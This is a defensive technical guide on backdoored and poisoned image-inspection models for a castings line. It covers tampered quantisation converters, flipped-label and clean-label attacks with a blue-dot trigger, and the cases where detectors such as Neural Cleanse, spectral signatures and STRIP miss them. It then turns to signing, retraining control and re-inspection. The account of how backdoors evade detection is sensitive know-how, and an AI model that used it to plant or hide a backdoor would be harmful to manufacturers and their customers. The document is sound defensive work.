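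Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, showed that a tampered converter can produce such a file. Their attack, QURA, starts from a model with no backdoor and the calibration images that the user supplies. It adds a trigger to copies of these images and estimates how rounding each weight up or down would affect the backdoor and the accuracy on clean images. It then rounds some weights to strengthen the backdoor and most of the others to preserve accuracy. On VGG-16, the attack succeeded every time and reduced accuracy by 0.8%. A preliminary test in the paper suggests that the attack is harder at 8 bits than at 4, because smaller rounding steps leave less room for manipulation.

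The attacker could be someone who tampers with an open-source conversion tool, or an employee of a company that converts models for others. Chen and colleagues mention real cases of malicious software packages and a reported case of sabotage by an intern, but none that involved tampering with rounding. QURA calculates its trigger during conversion, so to attack a castings line, the attacker would also have to obtain that pattern and reproduce it on castings.

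If a converter is supposed to round to the nearest value, a factory can check it by recalculating the integers from the original weights and the step sizes. A weight of −0.34 stored as −4 at 4 bits, for example, would show that the converter didn't round to the nearest value. This check doesn't work for converters that deliberately round differently to preserve accuracy, as EFRAP does. For those, the factory has to trust the tool's publisher or convert the model on a separate computer with a copy of the tool from a reliable source.

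### Can detectors read a quantised model?

Pandey and Ye report that none of the five detectors they tested found the backdoor after 8-bit quantisation. Four of the five had already missed it in both full-precision models, so the whole drop in detection comes from Neural Cleanse. This detector searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model choose a given class and flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. It detected the backdoor in both full-precision models but in neither 8-bit model. Pandey and Ye used the detectors' standard settings and acknowledge that tuning might have helped.

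The search seems to have broken down on the 8-bit models, judging by the sizes of the patterns it found. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, the pattern for every class had a size of 27.9. On the full-precision model, the pattern for the target class had a size of 215.6, and the median over all classes was 282.1. The backdoor itself hadn't become harder to find. The 8-bit models had the same accuracy and attack success rate as the originals, so a small pattern that fooled an original would almost certainly have fooled its 8-bit copy.

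Neural Cleanse uses gradients both to change the model's answer and to keep the pattern small. Without a gradient from the model, it only shrinks the pattern, and does so in the same way for every class. Pandey and Ye blame the rounded weights, which they think create flat regions where the search gets stuck. Their 4-bit test is evidence against this. It used much coarser weights but did the calculations in floating point, so gradients were available, and Neural Cleanse flagged the GTSRB model. It missed the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy had fallen to 52.7%. The more likely cause is PyTorch's 8-bit arithmetic, which is designed for running models and normally doesn't pass gradients back. A single 8-bit layer at the end of the network would be enough to block the gradient.

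Other researchers had met the same obstacle. Tian and colleagues didn't run Neural Cleanse on their quantised models because of the "zero-gradient issue", and Li and colleagues consider gradient-based defences largely infeasible on such models. Pandey and Ye also cite a 2024 evaluation by Hua Ma and colleagues, which tested four defences on quantised models and found they performed worse.

Detection can still work on a quantised model if the method doesn't need gradients. Tian and colleagues used MNTD, a classifier trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones using examples of both. For three networks on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.49, 0.77 and 0.87 before quantisation, when the backdoors were inactive, and 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00 afterwards. These figures come from only five backdoored and ten clean models per network. MNTD also needed 4,096 example models for each kind of network and image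 set, which is far too much work for a factory that wants to check one castings model.

An easier solution is to multiply the stored integers by their step sizes and load the results into an ordinary floating-point network. This copy has the rounded weights, so a backdoor that depends on them should be active, and engineers can compute gradients through the copy. The 4-bit test on traffic signs used much the same method. The copy doesn't reproduce the rounding of values passed between layers, so engineers should check that it gives the same predictions as the installed file on a set of test images.

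### Checking both files

Tian and colleagues recommend testing the model in the form that will run, while Pandey and Ye recommend scanning it before quantisation. An inspection model needs both checks, because each can miss a backdoor that the other might find.

| Origin of the backdoor | Scan of the full-precision original | Test of the converted file |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning or a backdoored pretrained model | May find it, and all detectors can run | The backdoor is usually active, but searches that need gradients may fail |
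| Training designed to activate it after rounding | Likely to miss it | May find it, because the backdoor is now active |
| A tampered converter | Cannot find it, because the original is clean | May find it |

Comparing the accuracy of the original and converted files is not enough. In Tian and colleagues' tests, quantisation activated a backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Running both files on photographs of defective castings that carry the plant's usual marks, which also reveal shortcuts, is more useful. If the original rejects cracked castings marked with a blue dot and the converted file passes them, the conversion has probably activated or added a backdoor. An ordinary backdoor would make both files pass the marked castings, so engineers also need to compare each file's results on marked and unmarked castings.

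Some integrators deliver only the 8-bit file. The factory then can't scan the original, compare the two files or recalculate the rounding, so its contract should require the full-precision model, the converter's name and version, and the settings used.

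## Checking the data and the model before release

A model that catches every defective part in the test set may still miss defects after release. If it misses a share p of defective parts, it will catch all n in the test set with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n.

| Defective parts tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
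|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The castings test set has only 20 hairline cracks, so a model that misses one crack in ten would catch all 20 about 12% of the time. To reach 300 cracks, the factory would have to collect every cracked casting the line makes in 30 days. Photographing the same 20 castings 15 times each is no substitute, because the pictures would show only 20 different cracks.

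The calculation also assumes that the tested parts resemble those the model will inspect later. A perfect result on 300 unmarked castings gives no upper bound on the miss rate for castings with a blue dot. The mark is hard to guess, but an engineer who knows which one to try can detect the backdoor with a handful of parts. If a backdoor works 90% of the time, the chance that the model rejects five marked, cracked castings in a row is one in 100,000.

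### Test labels from the same pool

Wrong test labels can make a poisoned model look better than a sound one. Suppose, as before, that 12 of the 20 cracks in the castings test set are labeled "good". Both models below classify all the other images correctly.

| | Cracks missed | Errors counted with the false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, passes all 20 cracks | 20 | 8 |
| Sound model, rejects all 20 cracks | 0 | 12 |

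The poisoned model scores 99.6% and the sound one 99.4%, so an engineer who picks the higher-scoring model will install the poisoned one. Someone who did not help label the training set should therefore label the test castings, preferably by examining the metal as well as the photograph. If the factory keeps the castings, it can also photograph them again for the next model.

### Auditing the labels

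The simplest check on the training data is to have a second person label the images without seeing the first labels. A sample is enough to detect most attacks. After the attack on 60 hairline cracks, 60 of the 9,560 images labelled "good" show cracks. A random sample of 480 of these images has a 95% probability of including at least one crack, and one obvious crack is enough reason to review the rest. If the second person recognises only half of the cracks, the sample has to be about twice as large for the same probability of finding one.

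Checking a sample of the training images is unlikely to catch a single bad image, which is enough to do damage with the anomaly detector PatchCore. If one image of a crack is misfiled among 9,500 images of good castings, a sample of 480 has a 5% chance of including it. An engineer can also use the detector to score each training image against a memory bank built from all the others. A lone crack will stand out, but two similar cracks won't, because each has a close match in the bank.

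An automatic label audit compares each image with its neighbours in feature space. Deep k-NN, a method that Han and colleagues tested, finds the k images most similar to each image and flags that image if its label differs from the most common label among them. This can expose a clean-label attack, because the poisoned image has the label "good" but the features of a defective casting.

The deep k-NN audit can fail badly when labels have been flipped. If 60 of the 100 hairline cracks are mislabelled "good", and each crack's nearest neighbours are all other hairline cracks, most of those neighbours will be labelled "good". Deep k-NN then accepts the 60 wrong labels and flags the 40 correct ones. An engineer who looks at the flagged images will still notice that similar cracks have opposite labels, but a program that deletes the flagged images will leave only the mislabelled cracks.

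The choice of k also matters. Han and colleagues used the method's default, the number of images per class. The castings set has only 500 defective images, so if k is above 1,000, the majority is always "good" and the audit flags every defective casting.

### Looking for groups that do not belong

Activation clustering starts from a model trained on the suspect data. It takes the last-layer activations of all images in one class, splits them into two clusters and flags the smaller one. For example, the class "good" might contain 9,500 sound castings and 100 cracked ones with a blue dot. The model classifies both kinds as good but uses different features to do so, so their activations should differ and the 100 cracked castings should form their own cluster.

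However, the method produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. Two casting designs or two lamps would also give two groups, so someone has to look at the pictures to see what separates the groups. The smaller group is also not always the poisoned one. In Huo and colleagues' clean-label attack on weld images, half of the crack-free frames had the added light.

Activation clustering works much better against some attacks than others. In tests by Han and colleagues, it cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91% to 4%, but it reduced the success rate of Wicked-BadNets, another clean-label backdoor, only from 90% to 89%.

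Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for the direction in which the images of one class differ most. If φᵢ stands for the features of image i, μ for their average over the class and v for that direction, the score of an image is

sᵢ = ((φᵢ − μ) · v)²

The engineer removes the images with the highest scores and trains the model again. This works only if the poisoned images cause the largest variance. A share ε of the class at a distance d from the rest adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in its direction. For 100 marked copies among 9,600 images, a distance of 10 adds only 1.03. If the ordinary variance is 1 in that direction but 4 in another, because the factory uses two lamps, then v points along the difference in lighting, and castings with unusual lighting get the highest scores. At a distance of 20, the copies add 4.1, which raises the variance in their direction to 5.1, and the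 method finds them.

A later method, SPECTRE, first rescales the features so that the ordinary spread is equal in all directions. In the example, the copies would then stand out even at a distance of 10. SPECTRE lowered the success rate of Narcissus to 12% but left that of Wicked-BadNets at 90%.

In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found spectral signatures ineffective on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Averaged over several attacks and networks, backdoors still succeeded 41% of the time when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was poisoned.

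### Cleaning from 22 verified images

Unlike the checks described so far, SAGE, which Han and colleagues introduced in October 2026, starts from a few known examples of poisoned images. An expert examines some training images and confirms each as clean or poisoned. The standard set has 22 images: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones.

SAGE compares every other training image with these 22, using a network trained on a separate collection of photographs. For image i, it calculates

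ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over the verified images j. The similarity simᵢⱼ is at most 1, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and a larger τ gives the closest matches more weight. SAGE removes the image if its score ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.83 and is removed when τ = 13, but scores 0.22 and is kept when τ = 3.5. Han and colleagues report both values of τ, in separate tables, for what appears to be the same configuration, so anyone who uses the method should check this setting first.

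On CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in each test of three clean-label attacks on single images. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which between a third and a half were clean. Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisoned images.

These counts are better evidence than the reported drop in attack success. In the tests with networks trained from scratch, accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% even when Deep k-NN removed only 205 of 50,000 images. Removing so few images is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy. The networks in the comparison were probably trained differently, which could also have weakened the attack.

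SAGE cut the success rates of four clean-label backdoor attacks from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. It found only about half of the poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet.

For a factory, the main obstacle to using SAGE is finding the first two poisoned images, so it is more useful after an incident than as a routine check. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random rather than evenly from all classes, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. Twenty random castings would include one defective part on average, so images of rare defects would probably be among the first SAGE removed. The comparison network was also not trained on images of metal surfaces, and Han and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on images unlike ordinary photographs.

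### Searching the model for a trigger

If a contractor delivers only a model, there is no training data to check. The factory can still run Neural Cleanse, the pattern search from the tests on quantised models. It needs a small set of clean images and a model that provides gradients, which an 8-bit file may not do. For each class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern d that minimise

Σ loss(f((1 − m)x + m d), t) + λ‖m‖₁

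The first term pushes every image x towards class t, and the second keeps the mask small. To decide whether a mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse measures how far its size is from the median mask size across all classes, then divides this distance by 1.4826 times the median of these distances for all classes. A mask smaller than the median is suspicious if the result is above 2.

The search assumes one small trigger that works on every image. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that such searches can miss triggers that change from image to image, several triggers for the same class, or a trigger that looks like ordinary image content. In tests by Abad and colleagues, Neural Cleanse and two related detectors found backdoors planted with BadNets but missed successful Narcissus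 attacks.

### Trigger search with two classes

Inspection models usually have two classes, and Neural Cleanse cannot detect a backdoor in a two-class model by comparing mask sizes. Suppose the mask for "good" has a size of 20 and the mask for "defective" a size of 100. The median is 60, both sizes are 40 away from it, and both results are 40 / (1.4826 × 40) = 0.67. Any other pair of different sizes also gives 0.67, which is too low to raise an alarm.

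In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) test each class on its own instead of comparing classes. They take one image, look for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and apply that change to other images of the same class. A change made for one image seldom works on another in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the search tends to find the trigger, which works on all of them.

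They call the average share of other images that flip the expected transferability, ET, and raise an alarm when it exceeds 1/2. The threshold follows from a short argument. For two random images, let M be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, only one of the two changes works, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be either. Therefore

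ET = M + (1 − M − N)/2 = 1/2 + (M − N)/2

ET exceeds 1/2 exactly when M is larger than N. For example, ET is 0.15 when M = 0.05 and N = 0.75, and 0.94 when M = 0.90 and N = 0.02. N has been observed to be larger than M in clean models on ordinary images, but this does not follow from the formula.

Xiang and colleagues made two-class tasks from six public image sets and used 20 clean images per class. They counted a detection only if the method identified every target class.

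| Type of trigger the search looks for | Backdoored models detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |
| Faint pattern added to the image | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |

The patch search matters more for inspection, but if one delivered model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 9% of the search's alarms would be correct. An engineer should therefore test each alarm. The search produces a picture of the suspected trigger, which the engineer can print and stick on a few cracked castings to see whether the model passes them.

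Inspection images may cause a further problem that these tests did not cover. A thin dark line that makes one good casting look cracked will do the same to almost any other good casting, so even a clean model would have a high ET for "defective". The check is more useful for changes from "defective" to "good", which are the ones a dishonest supplier cares about. The smallest change that hides one crack will not hide a crack elsewhere, so a high ET for "good" would be suspicious. Castings that always crack in the same corner are an exception, since one patch could hide all the cracks.

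Another check needs only the model's answers. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mixes three clean images in varying proportions, including some that extrapolate far beyond the originals, and maps the model's answer to each mixture. In backdoored models, the target class tends to surround the three images on the map and leave them little area. One of the paper's two measures is the share of the map assigned to the three images' classes. With only two classes, good and defective, this share is always 100% if the images include both a good and a defective casting. A factory would have to start from three images of defective castings and measure how much of the map the model classifies as good. This variant needs its own trial on clean models.

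### Pruning and fine-tuning

Some methods try to remove a backdoor without first finding the trigger. Fine-pruning runs clean images through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least, and then fine-tunes the rest on clean images. Pruning can remove neurons that respond only to the trigger, whereas fine-tuning alone may leave those neurons unchanged.

Pruning inactive neurons could also remove one that the factory needs for inspecting castings. A neuron that responds only to hairline cracks is inactive on 99% of the training images. If the clean images used for pruning include few cracks, that neuron looks as inactive as one that responds to a trigger. The engineer should therefore include every defect type in the clean images and count missed defects by type after pruning.

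Some backdoors also share neurons with ordinary features, so pruning those neurons damages the model. In a TrojAI test on traffic-sign models, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after simple weight pruning. The pruning also lowered accuracy on clean images to 71% in backdoored models and 51% in models without a backdoor.

A newer method from the programme was trained to correct a network's internal values. It left the attack with a success rate of 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% or higher, but its training used 288 similar models, half of them backdoored, and no factory has such a collection. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean. If the factory has trustworthy images and a clean starting network, retraining is safer than repair.

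### STRIP

STRIP examines each image when the model is in use. It lays the incoming image over a number of clean ones and records how much the model's answers vary. An ordinary picture loses its features in the mixture and the answers become uncertain. A strong trigger survives and keeps forcing the same class. The measure is entropy, which for two classes is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the confidence in "good". At p = 0.5, H is 0.69, and at p = 0.98 it is 0.10. STRIP averages H over the mixtures and flags images with a low average.

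On the castings line, this would flag almost every good part, because a mix of two good castings still looks good and the model's answers stay steady without any trigger. It would make more sense to mix each incoming image only with images of clearly defective castings. A good casting without a trigger should then look doubtful or defective, whereas a casting with the blue dot should still pass. Large defects such as missing corners would suit this better than hairline cracks, which may vanish at half contrast. This method needs testing on the plant's own images before anyone relies on it.

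Mixing images can also destroy the trigger. Huo and colleagues' clean-label welding attack worked less often when the light spot was slightly dimmer. A mixture that halves the spot's brightness might keep the backdoor from activating, and STRIP would then miss it. If STRIP wrongly flags 1% of good castings, about 100 more parts a day need a second look. Engineers can measure this rate on stored images before release, and the plant can then decide whether to use STRIP in production.

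### Voting with a guarantee

Most of these checks depend on what poisoned images or triggers usually look like, and an attacker who knows the check can try to avoid it. A certified method instead guarantees that a limited number of poisoned images cannot change an answer, however they were made. One such method, deep partition aggregation, divides the training images into separate parts, trains one model on each and uses the models' most common answer.

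Suppose the castings program has 25 models, and a fixed rule based on the picture alone assigns each training image to one of them. For a certain cracked casting, 20 models vote "defective" and five vote "good". A flipped label affects only the model that trains on that image, so it can change at most one vote. Seven flipped labels could make the result 13 to 12, still "defective", but an eighth could reverse it, so the guarantee for this casting covers seven. If an attacker alters a picture, the rule may assign it to a different model, so one altered picture can affect two votes.

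The method is harder to use when defects are rare. Each of the 25 models trains on 400 images, of which about 20 show defects and four show hairline cracks. Models with so few examples may not recognise the defect at all, and the vote will then be consistently wrong. A guarantee against 60 flipped labels would require at least 121 models that all agree, and each would train on an average of fewer than one image of a hairline crack. The inspection computer would also have to run every model on every casting.

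The guarantee covers backdoor poisoning within the same limits, because it applies to any image, with or without a trigger. It does not cover a backdoor in a pretrained network that all 25 models start from, because they may all respond to the trigger.

### How far the published results can be trusted

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025 at leading conferences. They report that 73% used the simple image sets MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used ImageNet. Only 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

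Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that many defences that worked on easy images failed on harder ones. On ImageNet, most either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy. Only Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the training data, kept attack success below about 1% with an accuracy of 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, models trained with Meta-Sift reached only about 12% accuracy, even without an attack. They used every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results. But a factory would face a similar problem, because it can't tune a defence against a trigger it doesn't know.

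The TrojAI results are more encouraging. In five rounds of tests on image classifiers, the best trigger search reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. The teams could not see the test models, which makes these scores more credible than most.

These results still don't show how well a detector would work on a new kind of model. One team's detectors did well on the second-round models they were built for, but poorly on the fourth-round models. The programme also found that detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. Clean models also caused false alarms when they had learned shortcuts that behave like triggers. In inspection, these alarms are useful because such shortcuts also cause missed defects.

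*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing detectors could find patches pasted into photographs, including pictures of military vehicles, and found the detectors inadequate. The anomaly detector PaDiM had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.64, little better than guessing. PAD, a specialised patch detector, ranged from 0.63 to 0.90.

The paper's own method, AutoDetect, uses a network trained to reproduce ordinary photographs and looks for the small area that the network reproduces worst. It scored between 0.94 and 0.97. However, it examined areas of 25 by 25 pixels, the same size as the patches in the test, and a real defender would not know that size.

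PaDiM's failure may not apply to castings. It compares images position by position, which makes little sense for street scenes but suits parts held in a fixture. An anomaly detector trained on images without stickers might therefore be quite good at finding unexpected stickers in a castings training set.

### Which check can find which attack

Abbasi and colleagues match defences to attacks in a similar way. Data filters suit many attacks that use wrong labels or visible patches, while tampering with the model requires checks on the model file and its origin. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that the attacker has not changed the attack to evade the check.

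| Check | Wrong labels on one defect type | Clean-label attack on one image | Backdoor from mislabelled, marked images | Clean-label backdoor | Backdoor in a supplied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on unmarked parts with independent labels | Likely, with enough parts of that type | No | No | No | No |
| Test on defective parts with known marks | Sometimes | No | Only if the trigger is among the marks | Only if the trigger is among the marks | Only if the trigger is among the marks |
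| Second labelling | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Only if the mark looks suspicious | No |
| Nearest-neighbour audit | Only while wrong labels are a minority | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unlikely | No |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Sometimes | Uncertain | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| SAGE | Untested | Likely, once two poisoned images are known | Untested | Sometimes | No |
| Trigger search, with ET for two classes | No | No | Likely for a small, fixed mark | Sometimes | Sometimes |
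| Pruning and fine-tuning (repair, not detection) | May help if the new labels are correct | Uncertain | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| STRIP | No | No | Sometimes, if adapted to two classes | Sometimes, if adapted to two classes | Sometimes, if adapted to two classes |
| Voting (prevention, not detection) | Only against a few images | Only against a few images | Only against a few images | Only against a few images | No |

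## Protecting and monitoring the installed model

Test results from before release no longer apply if someone later replaces the model file or raises the threshold. A digital signature can reveal such a change, but not a backdoor that was already in the file when it was signed. The factory therefore also has to control retraining and keep checking the castings that the model passes.

### Signing the model

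Signing starts with a hash, a checksum that changes completely if one weight changes or the threshold goes from 0.1 to 0.6. A good hash function, such as SHA-256, makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same hash. A hash alone offers little protection on the inspection computer, because an intruder who replaces the model file can also replace the hash next to it. A signature avoids this problem because only a private key can create it, and the matching public key can only check it.

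For the castings program, signing works as follows:

1. An engineer collects every file that affects the program's decisions: the model, the settings for preparing images, the threshold and a version number.
2. A signing program calculates a hash for each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key, which never goes onto the inspection computer.
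4. At installation, the inspection computer calculates the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key.
5. The inspection program repeats this check every time it loads the model. If a hash or the signature doesn't match, it refuses the files and raises an alarm.

The program should check the same copy of the file that it loads. If it checks the file on the disk and then reads it again to load it, someone could swap the file in between. The plant also needs a plan for a failed check, such as inspecting by hand until an engineer has reinstalled the signed files. The program should not offer an "ignore and continue" button, because operators who want to keep the line running would press it.

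*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a public format for these steps from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OMS works with model files of any type and size. One signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. Users can sign with a plain key pair, with company certificates or through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to online identities. A key pair or a company certificate is the simplest choice for an inspection computer without internet access.

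The signing software is still new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the library in April 2025, and the OMS specification followed in June. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still the latest version in May 2026, was released on 10 October 2025. Its package page labels the library "alpha", an early stage of development.

OMS also can't force an inspection program to check anything. If the program has no built-in check, the factory can run the OMS tool from a start-up script, but anyone who starts the program directly bypasses it.

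### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files are identical to the ones someone signed with the private key, but it is no evidence that the model is sound.

| What happens | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the model file | Yes |
| An operator raises the threshold in the signed settings | Yes |
| A contractor plants a backdoor before the factory signs the model | No |
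| A tampered converter adds a backdoor, and the factory signs the 8-bit file | No |
| Someone reinstalls an older signed version with a known fault | Only if the program also checks the version number |
| Someone blurs the images before they reach the model | No, unless the manifest covers the program that prepares them |
| An intruder with administrator rights removes the check or replaces the public key | No |

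Converting the model to 8 bits changes its hash, so a signature on the full-precision model doesn't cover the file on the inspection computer. The factory should test the converted file and then sign it.

Factories have good reasons to adjust the threshold, and asking the developer for a new signature each time would be tedious. The quality manager could instead use a different key to sign a separate settings file containing the threshold. That file should also include the model's hash, because a threshold that suits one model may cause another to miss most cracks.

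### Permissions and updates

The account that runs the inspection program only needs to read the model folder. With read-only access, operators can inspect castings but cannot replace the model or the public key. One or two engineers have a separate account for installing updates.

Model updates may come from a plant server, through an integrator's remote connection or on a USB drive. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that an encrypted connection protects a model only during the download. A digital signature stays with the files, so the same signature check works for all three routes.

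Some products also protect the model against copying, for example by running it in an isolated area of the processor. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around such isolation. Preventing copies makes it harder for an attacker to study the weights, but doesn't by itself prevent anyone from installing a different model.

### Records of images and pretrained models

A signature on the finished model doesn't show which images were used to train it. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add information about training data to OMS. Until then, a factory can keep its own records of the training images and sign them like any other file.

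The most detailed official advice on such records is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend a signed database that accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. The person who changes an image or label signs the change. A training program should verify the database before each run and stop if the check fails. The agencies also recommend signature methods that can withstand quantum computers, which is sensible for an inspection computer that may run for ten years or more.

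For each image, the castings database could hold a hash, the casting's serial number, the time, the camera, the label and the name of the labeller. If someone then relabelled 60 hairline cracks, the database would have 60 entries in which the same person changed "defective" to "good". If that person gave the wrong labels from the start, there would be no changes to find. Because the records don't show whether a label is correct, the factory would need to look up everything that person labelled and ask a colleague to label it again.

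For a pretrained network, the factory should record the publisher, version, download date and hash, and link them to every model made from it. If the publisher later reports tampering, the factory can then find the affected lines. The NSA guidance also advises users to ask model suppliers for a formal certificate that their training data contain no known compromised data. An honest supplier could still be wrong, because many large public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change the picture behind it. According to the guidance, an attacker could gain enough control of one such collection to poison it for as little as $60.

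### Retraining on site

Each update on the line gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. It also produces a new model file, which the old signature doesn't cover. If the inspection computer holds the private key and signs its own updates, an intruder with access to that computer can also sign a malicious model.

The agencies recommend testing the model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it, and protecting those data as carefully as the original training data. For the castings, that could mean the following:

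- **Adding images.** Operators may propose images, but only named staff can add them to the training set or change a label. The program never adds a casting as "good" just because the model passed it. Otherwise, a model that misses hairline cracks would collect ten more examples of them a day with the wrong label.
- **Approval.** A second person, who doesn't earn a throughput bonus, labels each proposed image without seeing the first label. With five to ten images per update, this takes a few minutes.
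- **Testing.** The quality department keeps a locked test set on another computer. The new model goes to the test images, so nobody at the line can copy them into the training set or change their labels.
- **Going back.** The factory keeps earlier signed versions and the list of images used for each.

The test should compare the old and new models on the same castings. Suppose the update changes the answer for five of the 20 hairline cracks, and all five go from "defective" to "good". If a change in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all five changing this way would be 1 in 32 (0.5⁵). The overall score on the 2,000 test images would fall by 0.25 percentage points, which might seem acceptable for an update that adds a new casting.

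Going back to an earlier model conflicts with the rule that the program must refuse old versions. The factory can solve this by signing the earlier model again under a new version number. It should also remove the suspect images from the training set, or the next update will bring the fault back. If the factory has stored its photographs, it can run the earlier model on those taken since the bad update. It should first recall the castings that the earlier model rejects but the later one passed.

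### Counting rejects

An inspection computer can count rejects without a cloud connection. Someone should copy the counts to another computer after each shift, because an intruder could alter the originals.

The total number of rejects is a poor guide to whether the model is missing defects. At the low threshold from the cost example, the castings program rejects 248 parts a day, and this total typically varies by about 16 (the square root of 248) through chance alone. If the program missed ten hairline cracks that it would normally catch in a day, the drop would go unnoticed.

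A count by defect type is far more sensitive. The program outputs only "good" or "defective", so whoever rechecks the rejects has to record the type. A sound model that catches nearly all hairline cracks should reject about ten a day. If the cracks occur at random, the chance of a day with none is e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. If the model misses 60% of them, it rejects about 20 in five days instead of 50, which is also well outside normal variation.

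This comparison needs a reliable baseline. If a labeller poisoned the model before installation, its count of hairline cracks has been low from the first day, so the factory has to compare that count with results from an earlier model or from inspection by hand.

Counting rejects by supplier can reveal a foundry that regularly uses a backdoor, because its rejects suddenly fall. A better casting process would have the same effect, so the factory would need to re-inspect some of the foundry's parts to tell which happened. The counts are less useful if the foundry hides a single bad batch, because rejects then stay at their usual level instead of rising.

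On an inspection line, the speed of a change in the model's inputs or results is a poor guide to whether an attack caused it. The NSA guidance suggests that abrupt changes more likely indicate an attack, while gradual ones indicate drift, meaning that ordinary conditions have changed. But a new lamp can change the results overnight, and an operator who adds one false label per update can weaken the model over months. A backdoor may change nothing until the first marked casting arrives.

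### Re-inspecting parts that passed

The most direct way to find missed defects is to take a random sample of the castings that passed and inspect them by another method, such as a dye that seeps into cracks. Suppose the model passes all ten hairline cracks a day. If inspectors re-examine a share s of the passed castings, the chance that they meet at least one crack within d days is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^(10d)

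| Share re-inspected | Castings re-inspected per day | Days until the chance reaches 50% | Days until it reaches 95% | Cracked castings passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7 | 30 | 300 |
| 5% | 500 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

If the model misses 10 cracked castings a day, inspectors who check a 1% sample find one every ten days on average. They need 30 days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the 300 castings missed in that time would cost $300,000 at $1,000 each. If the inspectors recognise only half of the cracks they see, they need 60 days. A factory could therefore start with a 5% or 10% sample after each model update and reduce it to 1% later.

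One missed crack doesn't prove an attack, because even a sound model misses about one defective casting a day at the low threshold. A 1% sample should therefore find a miss about once every 100 days. Finding three in 30 days would be a strong warning, since that would happen with a sound model less than 1% of the time.

Re-inspection can also expose a backdoor, because the inspectors look for defects and don't need to know the trigger. If a foundry marks 50 defective castings a day and the model passes them all, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one within six days. But if the foundry marks only a single batch, and 50 of its 500 castings are defective and marked, a 1% sample includes a defective one only about 40% of the time. Taking 20 castings from every delivery raises this to about 88%. The supplier must not be able to predict which castings the inspectors will take.

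### Running known defective parts

The factory can also keep a set of defective castings and send them past the camera at the start of each shift. The model should reject every one. This tests the camera, lighting, model and threshold together within minutes.

Testing the model on parts with known defects is a good way to detect wrong training labels for those defect types. If flipped labels make the model miss 60% of hairline cracks, the chance that it rejects all five castings in a test, each with a different crack, is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Repeating the test on the same castings the next day adds little evidence about other cracks, but it can reveal a change. If the model rejected a casting yesterday and passes it today, someone may have replaced the model file or moved the lamp.

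The same castings won't reveal a backdoor, however often the factory runs them, unless they carry its trigger. In the blue-dot example, a clearly cracked casting without a dot still scores −4, and the model rejects it with 98% confidence, just as a model without the backdoor would. Adding the plant's usual marks to the castings helps only if the attacker chose one of those marks as the trigger.

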